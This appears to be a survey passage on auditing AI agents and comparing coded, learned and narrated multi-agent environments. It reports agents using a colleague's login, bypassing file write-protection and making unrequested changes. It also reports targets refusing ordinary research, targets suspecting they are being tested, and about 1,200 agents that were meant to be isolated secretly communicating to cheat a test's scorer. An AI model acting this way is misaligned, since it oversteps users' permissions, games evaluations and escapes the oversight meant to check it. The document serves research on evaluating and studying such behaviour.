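In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took recorded sessions in which a person worked with a coding agent, cut each one off partway, and let a Petri auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. The target inherited a real project and history, so most of its environment did not have to be invented. Lim and Neo looked for overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for or would expect, in 100 sessions with three scenarios and three models.

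| Scenario | What counts as going too far | Model that did it most |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing something instead of answering | Kimi K3, about twice as often as the next |
| The target's own login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The file that needs editing is write-protected | Getting around the protection | GPT-5.6 Terra |

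On a general scale of overeagerness from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about 70% of the audits scored 1. Each model used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, so the order of the models for this behavior could be due to chance. The models differed most clearly when the researchers explicitly banned bypassing the file protection. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed it, while Kimi K3 still did in some sessions.

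The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, against 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that the same kind of auditor built from scratch. By this measure, the continuations looked about as real as the sessions they came from. In 5 of the 900 audits the target wondered whether it was being tested, but no target said outright that it was. However, the judge read the whole transcript, including the genuine part before the cut, so a realistic beginning could hide a less realistic end. The comparison also used only ten sessions, and Lim and Neo note that the judge and the auditor come from the same model family, which may have affected some of the scores.

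The method also can't cover every danger. It works for small oversteps because ordinary coding sessions give models chances to overstep, but a public recording of a model learning of its own shutdown would be much harder to find.

### Steering by the auditor

Researchers often tell a Petri auditor which failure interests them, and the auditor controls nearly everything the target sees. Early auditors sometimes pressed targets until they complied, while others stopped after one refusal. In audits about corporate wrongdoing, some auditors asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that then contacts an authority may only be following the auditor's hint. Anthropic improved the auditor's instructions but says the balance between persisting and stopping is still imperfect.

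Souly and colleagues saw an auditor change the task. The seed was a request for help making a model better at mathematics, but the auditor asked for help teaching a model to solve pupils' homework for them instead of explaining it. Some targets refused, which would have looked like reluctance to do ordinary research. The auditor had been told that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. When the researchers removed this line and similar hints from its instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often, so pressure from the auditor doesn't explain all the refusals.

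Going back and trying again is a subtler form of steering. Suppose a target misbehaves in 5% of conversations and the auditor tries eight branches. If the branches are independent, the chance that at least one shows the failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{8} \approx 0.34$$

Counting an audit as bad if any branch is bad would give 34%, while averaging over branches would give 5%. Souly and colleagues therefore report the average, the last branch and any branch separately. Auditors often go back to an earlier point when a target voices suspicion, so the last branch looks more convincing than the audit as a whole.

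Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the trade-off by giving the auditor 235 turns to spread over many branches, at a cost similar to critique refinement. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audits, but it was far less realistic. This kind of search makes sense for a company that wants to find and fix failures before release, but it is a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter them.

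Comparisons between models have a related weakness. In a post on individual cases, Anthropic points out that a model's failure rate may be low partly because testers didn't find the set-up most likely to make it fail. The judge also adds bias. As a judge, GPT-5 gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini better marks than other judges did, but it mostly agreed with them about models from other companies.

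### Mostly one agent at a time

Nearly all of this work tests a single agent. In Melting Pot's terms, a standard Petri audit has one focal agent, and the auditor supplies the environment and the entire background population. Petri 2.0 added seeds about collusion among several agents, but the audit still has only one target, so the auditor has to write what the other agents say.

Suppose the target sets prices for a shop, and the auditor, playing a rival's pricing agent, sends it a message proposing a secret agreement. The audit can show whether the target accepts, but not whether two copies of the target would reach an agreement without anyone suggesting it, which is the kind of emergent behaviour that hide-and-seek and GovSim were built to reveal. Testing for that would take two targets and an auditor that plays only the customers and the market. The auditor could still steer the targets,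 for instance by inventing a market in which honest pricing ruins both shops.

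## The same problem in coded, learned and narrated environments

To find out how much of a result comes from the environment rather than the agents, researchers can build the same problem in two kinds of environment and compare the results. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) built a small housing economy first as a program with trained agents and then in Concordia with language-model agents.

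### A housing economy built twice

The coded version extends the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022 to study taxation. In the original, four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Without being assigned roles, skilled agents learned to buy materials and build, while unskilled agents learned to gather and sell.

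Trade follows fixed rules. Suppose one agent is selling a stone for three coins and another is selling one for seven. If a third agent then offers eight, the program picks the cheaper stone and sets the price at three, because the seller's order came first. An agent can't offer more coins than it has, so Ana's purchase in the bakery could not happen here.

A separate network, the planner, sets the tax rates. One of its possible goals is to maximise

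$$\text{eq}(C) \cdot \text{prod}(C), \qquad \text{eq}(C) = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}(C), \qquad \text{prod}(C) = \sum_i C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the number of coins agent $i$ has, $N$ is the number of agents, and the Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. Two agents with 30 and 10 coins have an equality of 0.5 and a total of 40, which gives 20. Two agents with 18 coins each have an equality of 1 and a total of 36, which gives 36, so the planner would prefer the poorer but more equal pair.

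Dizaji's version has six agents and adds iron, so there are three kinds of house, each made from a different pair of materials. Three agents are experts. The other three are novices, who can buy finished houses from the experts or buy enough skill to build their own. The agents also rank the three materials, and tax money goes into producing more of whichever material ranks highest. Dizaji compared three governing systems:

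| Governing system | Who ranks the materials | Who invests the taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Libertarian | Each agent for itself | Each agent |
| Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian | All agents, by vote | The planner, following the vote |
| Full-Utilitarian | The planner | The planner |

The planner sets the tax rates in all three. In the coded world, Dizaji also split the voting system into versions that count the votes of everyone, a random half, or the richest half.

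The Concordia version gives the same materials, houses and skills to six characters. Alice, Bob and Ellen are the experts, and Charlie, Dorothy and Jim are the novices. An added component tracks what each character owns, builds, trades, votes for and owes in taxes. The game master narrates and also does the planner's job. It sets the taxes, counts the votes under the voting system, and ranks the materials itself under the Full-Utilitarian system.

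### Sixteen runs and two answers

Dizaji ran the coded economy ten times and the narrated one six times, with one run for each combination of governing system and planner's goal. Dizaji averaged the coded results over pairs of runs that differed only in the planner's goal.

The question was which system gives agents the strongest incentive to build houses rather than trade houses or skills. In the coded world, the ratio of building to both kinds of trade was highest under the voting system, especially when everyone's vote counted. In Concordia, the voting system never ranked first. Agents seemed to build slightly more houses under the Full-Utilitarian system when the game master prioritized equality, and more under the Full-Libertarian system when it prioritized productivity.

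These results may conflict less than they appear to, because Dizaji compared ratios in the coded world and amounts in the narrated one. If agents go from building ten houses and trading five to building twenty and trading twenty, they build more, but the ratio of building to trading falls from 2 to 1. In Concordia's productivity runs, building and both kinds of trade rose under the Full-Libertarian system, so the amounts alone don't show which system had the highest ratio.

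A real conflict would be just as hard to explain, because the agents changed along with the environment. The coded agents learned by trial and error to increase their own reward, while the Concordia agents asked a language model what a person like them would do. The planner also changed, from a trained network to the narrator. The coded planner pursued either the product above or a sum of the agents' utilities weighted toward the poor. The Concordia planner pursued either equality alone, which two agents with one coin each would fully satisfy, or productivity alone.

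With one run per setting, chance could also account for the differences. Dizaji acknowledges this, and adds that 5,000 rounds of training may not be enough for the coded agents' behaviour to settle. Dizaji also calls the paper exploratory and says its findings need further evaluation, which is fair. The paper shows that researchers can build the same economy in both kinds of environment, but it can't establish what difference the environment makes.

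### A fishery saved by a mistake

GovSim's fishery is simple enough that we can work out exactly how a narrator could mislead a study. Suppose a language model keeps track of the lake in place of GovSim's code. Whatever the agents leave still doubles, up to 100 tons. Each month, five agents take 12 tons each, or 60 in total, but the narrator omits one of the catches and subtracts only 48. That leaves 52 tons, which would double to 104 but are capped at 100.

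| Start of month | Stock under the real rule | Stock according to the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 |

A fishery that should collapse in the third month appears to last forever. The agents could notice this, because in GovSim a mayor reads out every catch at the monthly meeting. An agent that added up the five catches would find that the stock should have dropped to 80. If none of them does, the full lake looks like proof that 12 tons is a safe limit. The agents might agree on that limit and keep to it, and the transcript would look like an excellent example of cooperation.

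A researcher could find the error by adding up the year's catch, which comes to 720 tons. The real lake can't yield more than 650 tons in 12 months, because the stock starts at 100 tons and grows by at most 50 tons after each of the first 11 months.

The mistake hides only a certain amount of overfishing. If each agent takes $x$ tons and the narrator counts four of the five catches, the lake stays full as long as

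$$2(100 - 4x) \ge 100, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x \le 12.5$$

The true limit is 10. At 13 tons each, the narrated lake does collapse, but in the fifth month instead of the third. A researcher who tested the narrator only with very greedy agents would see the lake collapse as expected and might conclude that the narrator works.

The opposite mistake makes careful agents look reckless. If each agent takes 10 tons but the narrator counts one catch twice, it subtracts 60 tons instead of 50, and the lake is empty in the third month.

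Occasional mistakes would do less harm here. After one correct month, the stock drops to 80, and it can't recover while the agents keep taking 12 tons. Even if the narrator forgot a catch every month after that, the stock would fall to 64, 32 and then 0. If the narrator forgot a catch at random in 90% of months, the lake would still have fish after a year in about 38% of runs. If it forgot one in half the months, that would fall to about 0.15%. The greater danger is repeated errors, which language models do make. In EnvSimBench, when a model got an update wrong that should have added a record, it had usually left the record out.

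A learned lake could produce the same result without an arithmetic error. Suppose every group in the recordings started with a full lake and took 50 tons or less a month. The stock would then be 100 tons at the start of every recorded month, and a network that always predicts 100 would fit the data perfectly. It might still predict 100 when new agents take 60.

### Separating the agents from the environment

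To separate the two causes, a researcher has to run each kind of agent in each kind of environment. Suppose that trained agents take 10 tons each, language-model agents take 12, and the narrator forgets one catch a month:

| | Coded lake | Narrated lake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | Lasts 12 months | Lasts 12 months |
| Language-model agents | Empty in month 3 | Lasts 12 months |

Dizaji's study tested only two of the four combinations, trained agents in the coded world and language-model agents in the narrated one. In the lake example, the results from those two would agree perfectly, and a researcher might conclude that both kinds of agent manage the lake well. The problem appears only when language-model agents are placed in the coded lake.

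The standard way to summarise such a table is the interaction,

$$I = (Y_{LN} - Y_{LC}) - (Y_{TN} - Y_{TC})$$

where $Y$ is the number of months in which there are fish to catch, $L$ and $T$ stand for language-model and trained agents, and $N$ and $C$ for the narrated and coded lake. In the example, $I = (12 - 3) - (12 - 12) = 9$ months. If $I$ were zero, moving to the narrated lake would affect both kinds of agent equally.

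A large interaction could mean that the narrator made a mistake, or that language-model agents fish differently when they read a livelier description of the lake. Three additions to the design help tell these explanations apart.

The first is a coded ledger. A short program receives the same catches as the narrator and applies the real rule, but the agents never see its result. With $\hat{h}_t$ for the narrator's stock and $H_t$ for the true total catch, the narrator's new error in month $t$ is

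$$d_t = \hat{h}_{t+1} - \min\big(100,\; 2(\hat{h}_t - H_t)\big)$$

as long as the catch doesn't exceed the stock. In the example, $d_t$ is 20 tons every month, which points to a recurring mistake. The gap between the narrator's lake and the ledger's grows from 20 tons to 60 and then 100. The ledger can't show how the agents would have fished in a correct world, because they were responding to the false stock. For that, the researcher needs separate runs in which the ledger overrules the narrator.

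The researcher can also record one run's catches and replay them in the coded lake and several times in the narrated one. Because the actions are identical, any difference comes from the environment, and repeated replays with the same narrator show how much its answers vary by chance. They may vary even with the model's random sampling switched off. Piatti and colleagues switched it off in GovSim and acknowledge that some randomness remained, partly because outside companies ran several of the models. However, replay doesn't show how agents would have reacted to a different environment. An agent that asked for 12 tons from a full lake might have asked for less if it had seen the stock fall to 80.

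Finally, the researcher can run the narrator on a different language model. If the fishery still lasts, the old narrator may still have been wrong, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The ledger would show whether they do.

All of this needs more than one run per combination. Suppose each combination gets five runs, and the fishery lasts in all five runs of one combination and in two of another. If there were no real difference between them, the chance of a gap at least that large would still be about 17% by Fisher's exact test.

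Practical details could also spoil the comparison. A trained agent outputs a number, so a script has to turn it into a sentence for the narrator and then extract the new stock from the narrator's reply. The trained agents should learn in the coded lake and stay frozen during the test, because if they trained in the narrated lake, they might learn to exploit the forgotten catch.

The design works because each agent's fishing can be recorded as a single number. If an agent offers to restock the lake from a neighbouring river, the narrator can respond, but the coded lake has no rule for the offer and the ledger contains nothing to compare. The crossed design is therefore best for checking a narrator on the parts of a problem that can be counted before letting the agents improvise.

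### The three kinds compared

| | Coded | Learned | Narrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building effort | People write every rule, which can take a few lines or as much work as a computer game | People need recordings of an existing world and must train a network | People describe the setting and choose what to track, then spend much of their time on checks and repairs |
| Actions allowed | Those the program provides for | Those that occur often enough in the recordings | Anything an agent can put into words |
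| Correctness | The program defines what happens, though its author may have meant something else | Good in common situations and poor in rare ones | Usually plausible, but often wrong when several facts change at once |
| Repeatability | Exact, if the random numbers are the same | Nearly exact with the same network, but retraining changes the world | Varies from run to run and changes with the language model |
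| Speed | Thousands to millions of steps per second | About 20 frames per second for video, faster for compact codes | Often several seconds per step |
| Scoring | Calculated from the true state | Calculated from a predicted state or read from generated images | Calculated from tracked quantities or judged by another language model |
| Typical misleading result | Agents seem skilled because they exploit a gap in the rules | Overuse seems harmless because the recordings contain little of it | Agents seem to cooperate or fail because of the narrator's bookkeeping |

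The learned column rests on the least evidence about cooperation. *GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence* (2025), a paper in favour of learned environments, notes that few studies have yet extended world models to several agents. It argues that such models should capture both the physical laws of a world and the patterns that arise when agents interact. A model of this kind suits a team that will stay together, but it is poorly suited to studying how agents deal with strangers, because it has learned the old partners' habits.

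A coded environment can compute a score exactly, but the score may still be a poor measure of cooperation. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt several Melting Pot games and gave each a measure of cooperation besides the reward. For Commons Harvest, the measure was the number of apples still on the map, but a high count can reflect waste as well as restraint. Agents that cared only about the others' rewards sometimes left apples for the others to pick, so the count was high although the group ate less. In the open version, these agents earned about 255 in total, while agents that shared all rewards equally earned about 420.

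### Speed and cost

Coded worlds have become much faster since Melting Pot came out. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote a range of popular games with JAX, a Python library that lets ordinary-looking code run on graphics processors. SocialJax does the same for social dilemmas. The table gives steps per second when the agents act at random. The last column uses 10,000 copies of each of the first two games and 4,096 of each of the others.

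| Game | Original, one copy | Rewritten, one copy | Rewritten, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked (cooking together) | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| Hanabi (a cooperative card game) | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| Commons Harvest | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

The gain comes from running thousands of copies at once. Each of the 4,096 copies of Commons Harvest runs at about 190 steps per second, so a 1,000-step episode takes about five seconds, compared with about a quarter of a second in the original. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of episodes, but doesn't help someone who wants to watch a single long one.

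Training speeds up less than the games do, because the agents' networks also take time to compute. In Rutherford and colleagues' tests, one training run was about 14 times faster than with existing software. When they trained many agents in parallel, the time per run fell by a factor of up to 12,500. In SocialJax, a billion steps of Coins took less than three hours, while the Melting Pot version took about 150 or 1,300 hours on the same machine, depending on the training software.

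The rewritten worlds differ somewhat from the originals, however. SocialJax uses different maps, and its agents receive a grid of numbers instead of a picture. JaxMARL's replacement for the StarCraft battles has simpler dynamics and a computer opponent that is harder to exploit. So a result from the fast version may not hold in the original.

The rewritten Commons Harvest runs a billion random steps in about 21 minutes. A narrated world is far slower. Suppose each step needs one call to a language model, which takes a second and costs a tenth of a cent. A billion steps, as in the original Melting Pot training, would take about 32 years one after another and cost $1 million. Running 4,096 copies at once would cut the time to under three days, but the cost would stay the same.

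If the agents are language models, fast code makes much less difference. GovSim's program does only trivial arithmetic each month, yet a full 12-month run takes about 680,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 124,000 of output. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a run cost between $0.30 with Claude 3 Haiku and $30 with GPT-4 at April 2024 prices. A run took about four hours on their own hardware and up to 24 hours through a company's service, which limits how fast users can send requests. If a narrator updated the lake once a month, it would add only 12 model calls per run.

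The crossed design would therefore be affordable for the fishery. Running each of the four combinations 20 times would take 80 runs, 40 of them with language-model agents. At GPT-4o's 2024 cost of about $5 per run, those 40 would cost about $200, plus a little for the narrator and for training the other agents.

### Worlds that already exist

Researchers can also use a world built for another purpose. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plans to study AI agents in EVE Online, a space game that has run since 2003. Thousands of players share one universe, where the economy depends on their supply and demand, and where they form alliances, fight wars and conduct diplomacy. The researchers want to study how agents learn continually, remember over long periods, plan weeks or even years ahead, and deal with many others who cooperate, compete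 and negotiate.

Such a game has coded rules that players have been testing for more than twenty years, and its social life is far richer than anything in Melting Pot. But researchers can't simplify it as easily as the fishery, and the language model behind an agent may have been trained on players' advice.

The biggest difficulty is supplying the other players. The project starts with an offline copy of the game, which protects live players but also removes the people who created the markets and alliances. In Melting Pot's terms, the copy is a substrate without its background population, and the researchers will have to fill it with agents. They next want to study how people and agents coexist in EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world. Moufarek and Bolton write that they would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once the technology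 is mature. They don't yet report any results on cooperation. Google also has a commercial interest in the game, since it bought a minority stake in the studio, Fenris Creations, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised it.

Agents may also start to interact in a setting that nobody built for studying groups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a security test found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised large joint projects to cheat the test's scoring program. This emergent behaviour was on a larger scale than in most experiments designed to find it, but the investigators had to reconstruct it from incomplete records, and AI tools that they describe as often unreliable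 did much of the analysis.
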